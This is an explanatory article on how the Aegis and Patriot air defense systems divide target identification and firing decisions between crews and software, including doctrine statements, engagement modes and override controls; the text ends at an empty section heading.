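# Automatic engagement modes of the Aegis and Patriot air and missile defense systems

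## What are Aegis and Patriot, and what does it mean for them to fire automatically?

Aegis and Patriot are American air and missile defense systems. Each combines a radar, computers and guided missiles to find and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Warships carry Aegis, while Patriot travels on trucks and trailers and defends troops and important sites on land. Both entered service in the early 1980s. Both have settings in which the computer can choose a target and launch a missile at it without a person approving that shot. Crews can leave those settings off, so that no missile launches until someone orders it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the automatic settings exist because a large raid could bring in more aircraft and missiles than human operators can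 handle.

### The two systems

The US Navy developed Aegis in the 1970s to protect ships against aircraft, anti-ship cruise missiles, and attackers on and under the water. It commissioned the first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga*, in 1983. All but three of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers now carry the system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025). Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway also operate, are building or plan to build Aegis ships.

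The main Aegis radar, SPY, steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna. It can search for targets, track them and guide missiles at the same time, and it can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A "command and decision" computer connects the radar to the weapons. On most Aegis ships, the missiles stand in vertical launch cells set into the deck. Officers and sailors operate the system from the combat information center, a room of consoles and large screens inside the ship.

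The US Army activated its first Patriot battalion in May 1982, according to *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Patriot's designers built it to counter high-performance aircraft, but its first combat use, in January 1991, was against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists 18 countries as operators.

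Patriot's basic unit is the firing battery, which has one radar, one control station, a power plant, an antenna truck and up to eight launchers. A launcher holds four of the older missiles or sixteen of the smaller, newer ones. During a battle, only the control station has people in it. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes a crew of three, with an officer and an enlisted operator at two consoles and another soldier handling communications. The person at one console starts and monitors engagements, and the person at the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion control center, with a similar pair of consoles, coordinates up to six batteries.

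### What they shoot at

Crewed aircraft are the hardest targets to identify, because enemy bombers, returning allied jets and airliners may be flying in the same area. A cruise missile flies under power like a small pilotless aircraft, often so low that a ship's radar may not detect it until it comes over the horizon. At 300 meters per second, a missile detected 25 kilometers away would arrive in less than a minute and a half. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and coasts along a high arc, then comes down steeply and much faster than an aircraft.

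U.S. Army manuals call aircraft and cruise missiles "air-breathing threats", because their engines take in air, and treat ballistic missiles separately. The 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* gives planners different battery layouts for the two groups and warns that the radar detects aircraft at shorter range when it is searching for ballistic missiles. Aegis ships long had to switch between one computer program for air defense and another for ballistic missile defense. A later software version, Baseline 9, does both at once, as Rich Calabrese, a Lockheed Martin director responsible for Aegis, explained in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*.

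Whether a target is an aircraft or a ballistic missile also affects the risk of friendly fire. A ballistic missile has no one aboard, so a shot at a real one cannot kill a friendly pilot. The danger is that the software or crew will mistake an aircraft for a missile.

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so it threatens the radar the crew is using to watch it. In 1987 the U.S. Army had Patriot crews set out decoys 400 to 600 meters to one side of the radar to counter such missiles.

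### From detection to kill assessment

Strictly speaking, an engagement runs from choosing a target to firing at it and judging the result. It depends on several earlier steps, and the military often calls the whole chain "detect to engage". In its 1987 Patriot manual, the U.S. Army described this chain and what the software and the operator do at each stage. Suppose an aircraft is flying toward an air base that a Patriot battery defends.

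The battery's computer sweeps the radar beam through an assigned sector, so no operator has to point it. The crew can narrow the search or switch the radar off. Switching it off loses every target and destroys any Patriot missile already in flight.

When the radar has a steady fix on the aircraft, software opens a track, which is the system's record of one detected object, with its position, speed, course and assigned identity. The battalion computer compares this track with those from other batteries so that one aircraft does not appear as two. Aegis computers similarly merge data from several sensors into a single track file, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems. A Patriot operator can delete a track, but if the aircraft is still in the search area, the radar will probably find it again.

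Next, the system identifies the track. In Patriot's automatic identification mode, software scores each track every few seconds on its location, speed, radio replies and any jamming signals. Keeping to a safe-passage corridor counts in an aircraft's favor, while entering a prohibited zone counts against it. The software uses the total to label the track a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. Crews cannot change the points for each item, but they can choose among three sets of values, for peacetime, increased alert and war. They also draw the zones and corridors, so a badly drawn map can produce a wrong label even if the software works correctly. An operator who disagrees with a label can change it with a switch.

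IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is a coded radio signal that a device on board an aircraft answers automatically. A correct reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, immediately identifies the track as a "true friend" without any count of points, even if an operator has labelled it hostile. A Mode 3 reply is weaker evidence because civilian aircraft send it too. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, which covers an IFF device that signals its results in beeps, instructs crews to treat a correct Mode 4 reply as a positive friend, a Mode 3 reply as a possible friend, and a wrong reply or silence as unknown.

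An aircraft that does not reply to an IFF challenge is not necessarily hostile. Its equipment may have failed, or the pilot may have loaded the wrong code or left the equipment off. Airliners do not carry Mode 4 equipment. Because IFF can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, identifying an enemy requires other evidence, such as where the aircraft is and how it is flying.

Suppose the aircraft does not reply, crosses a prohibited zone and is labelled hostile. The software first checks whether the rules in force allow fire at a hostile track in that area. It then works out how urgent the threat is, using the priority from 1 to 8 that commanders have given the defended site and the time left to launch. The computer finds that time by subtracting the missile's flight time from the time the aircraft needs to reach the site. If the aircraft is 70 seconds from the site and a missile would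 take 25 seconds to meet it, the crew has 45 seconds left to launch. The software puts the most urgent tracks in a queue, which it re-evaluates every second. An operator can ask to engage a target out of turn.

Patriot's computer chooses a weapon mostly by geometry. It predicts where a missile launched now would meet the aircraft, rules out targets the battery cannot reach, and selects a launcher. Battalion software can also choose which battery should shoot. Aegis makes comparable choices, such as whether to use a long-range missile early or wait and use something else, an example Calabrese gave The War Zone.

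Patriot's crew can select a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must order each engagement, or an automatic mode, in which the software selects and engages targets unless an operator intervenes. Whichever the crew selects, the computer sends a final identification friend or foe (IFF) query before launch. A valid reply in IFF Mode 4 cancels the shot, and a valid reply in Mode 1 or Mode 3 puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, the software skips this check and the launch goes ahead.

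People have little to do once the missile is in the air. The radar steers an older Patriot missile close to the target, then directs a special signal at the target. The missile picks up the reflection and relays it to the ground, where the computer calculates the final corrections. These missiles explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 is built to hit it, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*. Many Aegis missiles need a separate radar beam on the target in the last seconds, and a ship has only three or four devices to supply it. The SM-6, a newer missile for use against aircraft and ballistic missiles, carries its own radar seeker.

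Finally, Patriot's software determines whether the missile hit. If the missile stops transmitting at the predicted moment of impact, the software marks a probable kill. If no confirmation follows within a set time, it records a miss and evaluates the target for another shot. An operator can enter a kill or a miss by hand, but the U.S. Army advised operators in 1987 to leave this to the software unless they had definite information.

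### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves the shot. If the human is on the loop instead, the system fires unless a person stops it, so it will launch a missile even if the operator hesitates or does nothing. The radar, software and people may be exactly the same in both cases.

Work describes both Aegis and Patriot as "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", meaning that once activated they can select and engage targets while operators keep the ability to override them. He adds that both can return quickly to human control. Crews choose whether each system engages automatically, on Patriot mainly by selecting a mode and on Aegis through doctrine statements, which are rules that tell the computer what to do with tracks that meet stated conditions.

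Calabrese told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously "from day one", and that how much autonomy it is given depends on how far the crew trusts it. In the fastest engagements, he said, "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He expects operators to command by negation, letting the system proceed and stopping it when something looks wrong. As an executive of the company that develops Aegis, he has a reason to favor automation, but the few seconds a low-flying missile allows support his point. It is less clear how much an operator can learn in those seconds about whether to stop the system.

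### Automatic identification is a separate choice

The person who fires a Patriot missile may not have decided what the target is. In 1987, the U.S. Army described two independent settings on the system. Identification could be automatic or manual, and engagement could be automatic or semi-automatic.

Suppose the aircraft with the silent IFF is an allied jet with a broken transponder, and its pilot has strayed off course. With automatic identification on, the software adds up the points and labels the jet hostile. With engagement set to semi-automatic, the system doesn't fire until the operator gives the order. The operator sees a hostile symbol near the top of the queue, with a countdown beside it, and orders the shot, although no human has identified the jet. The operator's approval adds protection only if the operator has the time and information to question the label, and a reason to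 do so.

The manual's description also permits the reverse combination, manual identification with automatic engagement, though it does not show that crews ever used it. With manual identification, every track starts as unknown and an operator assigns the identities, except for the true friends that Mode 4 picks out. Software would then do the firing, but where the rules allowed fire only at hostile tracks, it would fire only at tracks that a person or a higher headquarters had called hostile. A reader therefore learns very little about a particular shot from the word "automatic" without knowing whether the software identified the target, fired at it, or did both.

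### The evidence

Many details of current settings are classified. The U.S. Army restricted its 1987 Patriot manual to government agencies until it approved public release in 1994, and even this version omits the point values used in identification. Manuals also describe how commanders wanted crews to work at the time, and practice may have changed since. In 1987 the Army called automatic engagement the preferred mode for Patriot. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Army no longer uses the mode because of past fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), although it remains in the system.

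Accident investigations describe more closely what crews and software did, but some are public only in summary or with passages removed. Former operators and researchers who studied the crews have described habits and pressures that are not in the manuals. Their testimony is often the only public source on how people behaved at the consoles, and it reflects the units and years each of them knew.

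## How do Aegis doctrine statements divide decisions between the captain and the computer?

An Aegis captain decides in advance which tracks the computer may act on and how much it may do before a person must approve. The crew enters these decisions as doctrine statements. Under most weapons statements, the computer prepares a shot and a person fires it. Under the Auto-Special setting, the computer also fires it unless someone stops it.

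*Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, gives the fullest public account of how crews use the statements. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and for the book he visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. The center's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained the system to him and had sailors demonstrate it in a simulator. Galluch knew Aegis very well, but he was also presenting his own community to a visitor. He described how a careful crew works, and some crews may have been less careful.

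### Rules that act on tracks

The Command and Decision computer governs what the ship's radar and weapons do. Operators use doctrine statements to control this computer, the radar program and the weapons control program, according to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text.

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule. The "if" part lists conditions on a track's properties, such as its range, altitude, speed, course or assigned identity. The "then" part names an action, such as sending an IFF query or firing a missile. The computer only checks whether the track's values meet the conditions, without needing to work out what the object really is. If the radar measures the altitude incorrectly, or an operator assigns the wrong identity, the computer applies the rule to the wrong value.

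Many doctrine statements do not involve firing. In his master's thesis, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003), Navy lieutenant Sharif Calfee described three kinds that help a crew identify what is in the sky. For the thesis, he interviewed Aegis instructors and built a computer model of an air-defense team.

- An IFF statement sends IFF queries automatically to aircraft at the ranges and bearings the crew has chosen.
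- An Identification statement assigns an identity to tracks that fit a pattern of altitude, speed and course. Crews typically used it for airliners, which fly predictably.
- A Drop-Track statement removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather, so that operators do not spend time on them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a crew can activate Aegis doctrine statements separately or together. They add that several sailors help identify a track and can still do so by hand when the system is in an automatic mode.

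These statements don't launch missiles, but they can affect which tracks missiles are fired at. If an Identification statement wrongly labels a track hostile, a weapons statement that applies to hostile tracks will then apply to it. A Drop-Track statement with loose conditions could remove the track of a real drone that looks like clutter on radar. Both risks are inferences from how the rules work.

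With IFF statements, an operator does not have to send each query, but the crew still has to decide how to interpret silence. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that advised sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to a contact that did not reply correctly. If time was short, they were to "assume that the contact is an enemy", even though the manual also warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

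### The four weapon settings

Scharre lists four engagement settings, which differ in how much the computer does and what a person must do before the ship launches a missile. A "firing solution" is the set of calculations and preparations needed to intercept a particular target with a missile.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supports the operators as they work | Choose the target, work through the firing solution and fire |
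| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Selects tracks that meet the rule and fires | Nothing for that shot, once the statement is active and the weapons are unlocked |

"SM" stands for Standard Missile, the family of missiles that Aegis ships use against aircraft and other missiles. Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, and only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop.

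A shot that needs approval usually involves more than one person. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) described an eleven-person team on a cruiser that coordinated air defense for a group of ships. An identification supervisor sent IFF queries and radio warnings. A tactical action officer led the ship's watch in the combat information center. A missile systems supervisor fired the missiles, but only under orders. In Auto-Special, these people are still at their consoles, but the computer fires without waiting for the order or the button press.

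Public accounts disagree about the two middle settings, Semi-Auto and Auto SM. Scharre treats them as separate steps, with Auto SM automating more of the engagement. Kahn and colleagues leave Semi-Auto out of their comparison of Aegis with Patriot and match Auto SM with Patriot's semi-automatic mode. In their table, Auto SM identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew, who then engage them manually. Calfee's thesis, one of their sources, also has only Auto SM and Auto-Special as weapons statements. But Calfee describes much more automation than their table does, with a weapons statement able to bring the missiles to the point where they need only a press of the Fire button.

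The difference would matter to an operator, because someone who receives a notification still has to work through the engagement and may notice a mistake on the way, while someone who finds a missile ready to fire only has to press a button. Scharre watched sailors use Semi-Auto and Auto SM as two different settings, so his list is probably the better guide to the software they had at the time. The settings may also have changed between versions. In all of these accounts, the system can launch a missile without a person acting on that shot only if the crew has programmed it to complete the engagement.

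A crew can apply different settings to different kinds of threat at the same time. Scharre gives the example of one statement that uses Auto SM against aircraft and another that uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

### An invented example

The two statements below follow that pattern. The conditions and numbers are invented, and real ones would be classified.

- Invented statement A, for aircraft: if a track has the identity "hostile", is within 40 nautical miles and is flying toward the ship, use Auto SM.
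- Invented statement B, for cruise missiles: if a track is within 15 nautical miles, below 300 feet, faster than 450 knots, heading to pass within 1 nautical mile of the ship, and has given no valid IFF reply, use Auto-Special.

Suppose that both statements are active and the ship's weapons are unlocked. An enemy bomber appears 35 nautical miles away at 20,000 feet, flying toward the ship, and an operator labels it hostile. The bomber meets statement A but is too high and too far away for statement B. The computer prepares the engagement and waits. If the tactical action officer doubts the label, the crew can hold off, and no missile will launch.

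A second track appears 12 nautical miles away at an altitude of 50 feet. It is flying straight at the ship at 600 knots, will arrive in 72 seconds, and does not answer the IFF query. It meets every condition in statement B, so the computer fires a missile unless the crew stops it. If everyone hesitates or is busy with the bomber, the missile still launches.

Calfee and Rowe describe Auto-Special as a setting for this kind of threat, a fast anti-ship missile that the ship detects when it is already very close. Their simulation helps explain why, since it lets a cautious officer take up to 30 seconds to classify a contact, which would use more than a third of the 72 seconds. They chose the 30-second figure after talking to air-defense experts and did not measure it, so it is only a rough guide.

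The third track is an allied jet returning from a mission with a broken IFF transponder. It is 14 nautical miles away at 250 feet, flying toward the ship at 480 knots. It also meets every condition in statement B, so the computer fires at it unless somebody recognizes the jet and intervenes. The software has worked correctly, but the rule's conditions fit both a missile and a low-flying jet.

The captain could make that mistake less likely by raising the minimum speed to 550 knots, or by limiting the statement to the directions from which an attack is likely. But Aegis would then no longer fire automatically at a slower missile, or at one from an unexpected direction, so the crew would have to notice it and fire themselves. The captain could also leave the statement unchanged and keep friendly aircraft out of the area, but this works only if every pilot knows about the restriction and follows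 it.

An airliner at 30,000 feet with a neutral identity would not meet the conditions of either statement, so the computer would not fire at it. The crew could still fire, because the statements limit only what the computer does automatically. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* decided to fire themselves when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Writing and testing the statements

A crew starts writing its doctrine statements months before it deploys. Galluch told Scharre that each ship has a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. The board considers the ship's expected missions, intelligence about possible enemies, and conditions in the region, then recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and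 Iranian missiles pose different threats.

The board also sorts the statements into packages for two kinds of situation. Non-saturation statements are for when the crew can examine each possible threat with some care, and saturation statements are for when there are too many incoming missiles or aircraft for operators to keep up. Galluch said he would group the saturation statements so that one button activated all of them. Auto-Special belongs mainly in the saturation package, for what he called a "kill or be killed" situation.

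Naval planners had worried about saturation before the first Aegis ship entered service. *Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981), an article in the journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away and flying at three times the speed of sound, which would arrive in about three minutes. In that time the defenders had to complete every step from detection to kill assessment, agree which ship should shoot, and fire again if the first interceptor missed. In a large attack they might have to manage several dozen such engagements at once.

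Galluch gave much the same explanation. He thought manual control worked well against one or two threats. But the watch in the combat information center has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats. If cruise missiles then arrive from several directions, the watch can miss one. He wanted a person in the loop "as much as possible", but accepted that at some point a crew could no longer manage.

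Testing has to cover how the statements work together as well as what each one does. In the invented example, a hostile jet that dived to 200 feet and came within 15 nautical miles at 500 knots could meet the conditions of both statements, one of which makes the computer wait for a person while the other makes it fire. The crew needs to know which statement will take effect before relying on them. Galluch said that crews examined these overlaps when they built a package and checked that it produced the defense they expected.

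The crew tests again when the ship reaches its operating area, activating the weapons statements with the weapons locked and watching whether any local traffic would have triggered a shot. A rule that is harmless in the open ocean might match a helicopter flying to an oil platform. The test covers only traffic that passes while it is running, so it would not catch the allied jet with the broken transponder unless such a jet flew by during the test.

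### Who may activate them

Only the captain has the authority to activate weapons statements. The captain can delegate it in advance to the tactical action officer on watch, but must do so in writing in the ship's official orders. The captain is likely to know the system well. Galluch, for example, had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command of the USS *Ramage*.

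Scharre describes doctrine statements as a way for captains to make certain decisions ahead of time. The captain decides what should happen to a low, fast, silent track before one exists, and the computer later applies that decision to a track the captain may never have looked at. People disagree about whether this counts as human control, but it does make clear who is responsible for the rule.

Galluch said that ships did not sail with weapons statements active unless they expected a fight. He was comfortable spending months in the Persian Gulf with none active, as long as they were built, tested and ready. Activating them took seconds, and even a manual shot was quick. A captain therefore loses little by leaving them off in quiet waters, if someone recognizes an attack in time to turn them on. That would be harder in a surprise attack, when the crew may have no warning before the first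 missile appears.

Enlisted sailors put the captain's decisions into the system. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (AEGIS) (FCA)* (2025), a job standard for the enlisted sailors who run and repair Aegis, lists configuring the system to the commanding officer's battle orders and carrying out pre-planned responses among their tasks. Both tasks start at pay grade E-4, the most junior grade of petty officer. Classifying an air contact starts two grades higher, at E-6, so the Navy expects more experience from the sailor who judges what a contact is than from the one who sets up the system.

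### The key, the demonstration and the abort button

Even an active Auto-Special statement cannot launch anything while the Fire Inhibit Switch is off. The switch is a hardware lock operated with a key. Inserting the key turns on a red light, and turning the key to the right changes the light to green, which means the ship's weapons are live. When the light is red or the key is removed, no launch voltage can reach the missiles. A software fault or a badly written statement cannot bypass the switch, so crews can safely test weapons statements at sea.

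Scharre saw the switch in use when Galluch's team fired simulated shots in each setting. Galluch played the captain, and qualified sailors sat at the kinds of consoles they would use on a ship. They started with a manual shot. Galluch ordered them to target a track, and three sailors reported each step as they completed it. He then ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key to green and gave the order to fire. By Scharre's watch, the process took well under a minute.

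In Semi-Auto, the computer produced part of the firing solution, and the time fell by more than half. The team then took a shot in Auto SM, but Scharre gives no time for it. In Auto-Special, the track appeared, the officer turned the key to green, and a sailor announced the launch after what Scharre called "only a handful of heartbeats". After the shots, the officer turned the key back to red.

The timings are rough, and the conditions were easy. The sailors knew that a target was coming, handled one track at a time, and had no reason to suspect that it was an airliner. The demonstration shows how much time automation can save in preparing and firing a shot, but it gives little indication of how long a crew would need to identify an uncertain contact, the step where a fatal mistake is most likely.

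In the Auto-Special shot, the officer used the key to unlock the weapons after the simulated threat had appeared, so a person had to act before that missile could launch. Scharre took this as a sign that the crew respected the automation but did not trust it. In a real saturation attack, though, locking and unlocking the weapons for each target would lose much of Auto-Special's speed. A crew would probably leave the key on green, and the computer could then fire at each new track that met the rule without further human action.

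For the last shot, Galluch let the computer fire in Auto-Special and then ordered the crew to abort. They pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight. The crew can therefore try to correct a mistake after launch as well as before. This helps more when the target is far away, because someone may have time to see that it is friendly. If the track is only a few miles away, the few seconds that the abort took in the simulator could be most of the missile's flight. At any distance, someone has to recognize the mistake using the same screens on which the crew saw no reason to stop the shot before launch.

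### What newer software changes

The Navy has updated Aegis since Scharre's visit. In 2021 Calabrese, the Lockheed Martin director, told The War Zone about several additions that affect how people and the computer share the work. The Above Water Sensor Coordinator divides tasks among the ship's sensors so that the main radar does not have to handle every task, and similar software coordinates weapons. The system can also show operators the probabilities or reasons behind its choices, which might help them decide whether to stop a shot if they have time to read the information.

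Aegis is also drawing on more data from outside the ship. Calabrese said that engineers had used an F-35 fighter in experiments to report targets that the ship's radar could not detect. This could give a crew earlier warning and more time to think. But the computer may then apply a doctrine statement to a track that the crew cannot check with their own radar, so an error made elsewhere could lead to a shot.

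Machine learning is used at an earlier stage, in radar signal processing, where it helps filter out background noise and pick out small drones, according to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article from the Navy's engineering center at Dahlgren. This is close to the job of a Drop-Track statement, but it is harder to oversee. A crew can read and change the conditions in a statement it wrote, while it is usually much harder to find out why a trained model treated one faint signal as noise and another as a drone. In Watermolen's outline of a normal engagement, operators still select the weapon, and the computer then calculates the intercept.

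The captain still chooses how much to automate, but these changes make the crew more dependent on software that the Pentagon has not finished testing. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) for fiscal year 2024, describes continuing concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the SPY-1 radar and the Aegis displays. An operator supervising Auto-Special relies on those displays to see what the computer is about to do.

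The test office had too little data to judge how effective Baseline 9 or its successor, Baseline 10, would be in combat. In March 2024 the USS *Jack H. Lucas*, the first destroyer of its type with Baseline 10, took part in a test against a ballistic missile target. Problems with the new radar and Aegis kept the Navy from collecting much of the data it wanted. The Navy expected its assessment of Baseline 10 to continue through fiscal year 2028.

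## How do Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes work?

In Patriot's original design, the crew puts the whole battery in either semi-automatic or automatic mode. The software ranks the targets in both modes, but it waits for an operator's order before firing only in semi-automatic mode. Unlike Aegis crews, Patriot crews do not write a rule for each kind of threat, but people also influence the system through values they enter before the battle, such as which sites to defend and where friendly aircraft will fly.

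The U.S. Army's 1987 field manual FM 44-15-1, *Operations and Training Patriot*, has the fullest public description of both modes. It was written when Patriot's job was to shoot down aircraft. The Army has upgraded the software several times since, so today's switches and displays may differ from those described here.

### The two consoles

A battery's crew works in a shelter on the back of a truck. The tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant each sit at a console with a map-like display of tracks, an area for tables and a panel of switches. To act on a track, an operator first selects it on the screen, which the Army calls "hooking."

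In the 1987 instructions, the assistant starts an engagement by pressing the Engage switch. The officer guards against firing on friendly aircraft and may have to correct an identity, for example when an aircraft labeled hostile gives a good Mode 3 reply to an IFF query. Automatic mode therefore takes over much of the assistant's work but little of the officer's. Someone still has to notice a wrong label, and in automatic mode must do so before the software fires.

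### Values entered before the battle

Before a battery can fight, operators fill in a series of forms on their screens, a process the Army calls initialization. The battalion normally enters the data common to its batteries, including the defended sites, the zones and corridors used for identification, and the areas where batteries may fire, and sends it to them over a data link. Each battery adds local details, such as the exact position and direction of its radar.

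Some of these entries affect the point count that Patriot uses to identify aircraft automatically. The battalion can draw prohibited zones and safe corridors, mark places where friendly or hostile flights begin, and decide whether jamming or appearing suddenly on radar counts as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Operators can switch zones on and off during a battle. The Army advised batteries with overlapping coverage to use the same zones and values, since otherwise they could identify the same aircraft differently.

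Identification has its own setting. In 1987 the Army preferred to keep it in automatic mode, even when a higher headquarters had authority over identities. The Army expected the software to label tracks faster and more consistently than people, freeing operators to concentrate on unusual cases. Its condition was that the people setting up the system choose the criteria properly.

A hostile label does not by itself permit automatic fire. The crew also sets a weapons control status, which determines which labels the software may fire at:

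| Weapons control status | Track with an unknown label | Track with a hostile label |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Software may engage | Software may engage |
| Tight | Software may not engage | Software may engage |
| Hold | Software may not engage | Software may not engage, but an operator can |

The software never engages a track with any of the friendly labels. If nobody selects a status, the system uses Tight.

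One status covers the battery's general area, but the battalion can define zones inside it with their own statuses. These zones can limit where a battery in automatic mode fires automatically. For example, if the battalion places a Hold zone over an area where friendly aircraft refuel, the software will not start an engagement there, although an operator can still order one against a hostile track.

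### The to-be-engaged queue

Tracks that pass these checks can enter the to-be-engaged queue, the software's ranked list of targets. Targets that an operator has already ordered the system to engage go to the top. The software sorts the rest by the priority of the site they threaten. Among targets that threaten sites of equal priority, those with less than ten seconds left to launch come first, followed by those a missile can reach soonest. Targets that would reach the site before a missile could stop them go last.

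The ranking depends on what people entered earlier. For instance, the battery counts as a defended site only if someone enters it as one. The Army recommended giving the battery the same priority as the most important site it protects.

Operators can display the queue beside a list of targets the battery has already fired at. When the ranking changes, the operator sees the new order only after pressing a switch again. Until then, a blinking track number shows that the displayed order is out of date. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who misses the blinking could engage a less urgent target first. In automatic mode, the software could fire at a track the operator did not expect to be next.

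### One aircraft in both modes

The aircraft in the earlier example did not reply to the IFF query. The software has labelled it hostile, and about 45 seconds remain to launch. In this example, the weapons control status is Tight, and the aircraft will be close enough for a good shot in 5 seconds. The times are invented, but the steps follow FM 44-15-1.

In semi-automatic mode:

1. The aircraft appears in the queue with two countdowns. One shows 5 seconds until a good shot is possible, and the other shows 45 seconds until the last useful moment to launch.
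2. The first countdown reaches zero, but the software does not fire.
3. The assistant presses the Engage switch, ideally before the second countdown reaches zero.
4. The software checks that the aircraft is still eligible, selects a launcher, sends a final IFF query and launches a missile.

No missile launches unless someone presses the switch. After about 45 seconds, a missile can no longer reach the aircraft before the aircraft can reach the base.

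Automatic mode adds an operator override time, which the crew or battalion can set anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds. During this time the target must stay in the queue so that an operator can review it. With a setting of 15 seconds, the sequence would be:

1. The aircraft appears in the queue, and the first countdown shows 15 seconds until the software fires.
2. After 5 seconds a good shot is possible, but the software waits. A dash beside the countdown shows that only the override time is delaying the launch.
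3. If nobody intervenes, the countdown reaches zero. The software makes the same final checks and launches a missile.

When the first countdown reaches zero, the operator can take a good shot if the system is in semi-automatic mode, but the software is about to fire if it is in automatic mode. An operator who forgot which mode was on could wait for a decision that the software had already made.

The override time gives the crew a definite chance to review a target only if it is set above zero. Even then, if the aircraft first appeared with only 8 seconds left to launch, the system could not wait 15 seconds and still fire in time. FM 44-15-1 lists both requirements but does not specify which takes priority.

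The two modes can also lead to different shots. The Army advised operators to consider waiting for a better shot if a hill is likely to hide the target before the missile arrives, but the software in automatic mode does not delay for this reason. In automatic mode, the software applies limits on which targets justify using up the remaining missiles, whereas the battalion operator has to apply them in semi-automatic mode.

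### Correcting or stopping the software

In automatic mode, an operator can still order an engagement early or out of turn. Before firing at a track labeled friendly, the operator must relabel it hostile. The system also rejects an order if no launcher is available or a missile could not reach the target within the battery's coverage.

An operator who suspects a mistake can stop the software from firing in several ways:

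- **Change the label.** A friendly label removes the track from consideration.
- **Put a hold on the track.** The software checks for orders such as "cease fire" and "engage hold" before launch and stops processing the target if it finds one.
- **Restrict the whole area.** Selecting the Hold status prevents automatic engagements throughout the battery's general area.
- **Leave automatic mode.** After a change to semi-automatic, the software waits for an operator's order.

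Two of these controls may do less than a hurried operator expects. Changing an aircraft's label from hostile to unknown does not necessarily protect it. When automatic identification is on, the change clears the old identity and lets the software assign a new one, which could be hostile again within seconds if the evidence has not changed. The Hold switch applies to the general area but not to active zones with their own statuses, so the software could still fire inside a Free zone.

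An operator can still abort a Patriot missile after launch, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Switching off the radar would also stop the missile, but the battery would then be unable to detect real attackers.

### The battalion and the battery

The battalion control station has no radar and relies on tracks from the batteries and other units. Its two operators, a tactical director and an assistant, divide the work much as a battery crew does, and so do their counterparts at brigade. According to a later U.S. Army manual, the battalion and brigade directors discuss identification on one voice circuit, while their assistants handle engagements on another.

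The battalion compares the batteries' identifications. If they disagree and the software cannot resolve the conflict, an operator receives an alert and decides which identification is right. This gives people a chance to catch an error that one battery might miss. It would not help if every battery made the same error because they all applied the same badly drawn zone.

The battalion also keeps its own queue, but its computer has no information about which targets are in each battery's queue or how the battery has ranked them. For each target, the computer selects a preferred battery and a second choice, and it tends to favor a battery with more missiles. After one battery fires, the battalion sends cease-fire messages to the others tracking the same target, which helps keep them from wasting missiles on it.

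The battalion and the battery have separate mode settings. Under centralized control, the battalion directs the battery's engagements. Under decentralized control, the battery can start engagements itself within the rules in force. According to the U.S. Army's FM 44-15-1, the battalion can engage automatically only if the battery is also in automatic mode and under centralized control. The battalion's computer can then choose a target and a battery, and the battery can launch without anyone at either level pressing a switch for that shot.

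In semi-automatic mode, a shot ordered by the battalion normally requires action by both the battalion and the battery. The battalion assistant presses Engage, and an alert appears on the battery assistant's screen. The battery assistant acknowledges the alert, which hooks the target, and then presses Engage. Although two people act, the second is carrying out an order from above and may have little reason to check the target's identity again.

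The manual is less clear about a second battalion switch, called "process for engagement". In one passage, pressing it sends the same alert to the battery, whose operator must then order the shot. In another, the battery's computer fires at the right moment "without further operator action", even though the battalion may be in semi-automatic mode. The difference may depend on the battery's own mode. If so, a battalion operator would need to know that mode to tell whether another person must approve the shot.

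The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997) includes a method called management by exception, in which controllers at higher headquarters step in to prevent prohibited engagements instead of directing every one. A battery crew could then be in the loop, ordering each shot, while its headquarters was on the loop, able to stop a shot but not ordering it.

If a battery loses contact with its battalion, FM 44-15-1 allows it to link directly with other batteries and exchange tracks and engagement decisions. The batteries can continue fighting, but without the battalion operators who normally resolve disagreements between them.

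### Where the automatic logic came from

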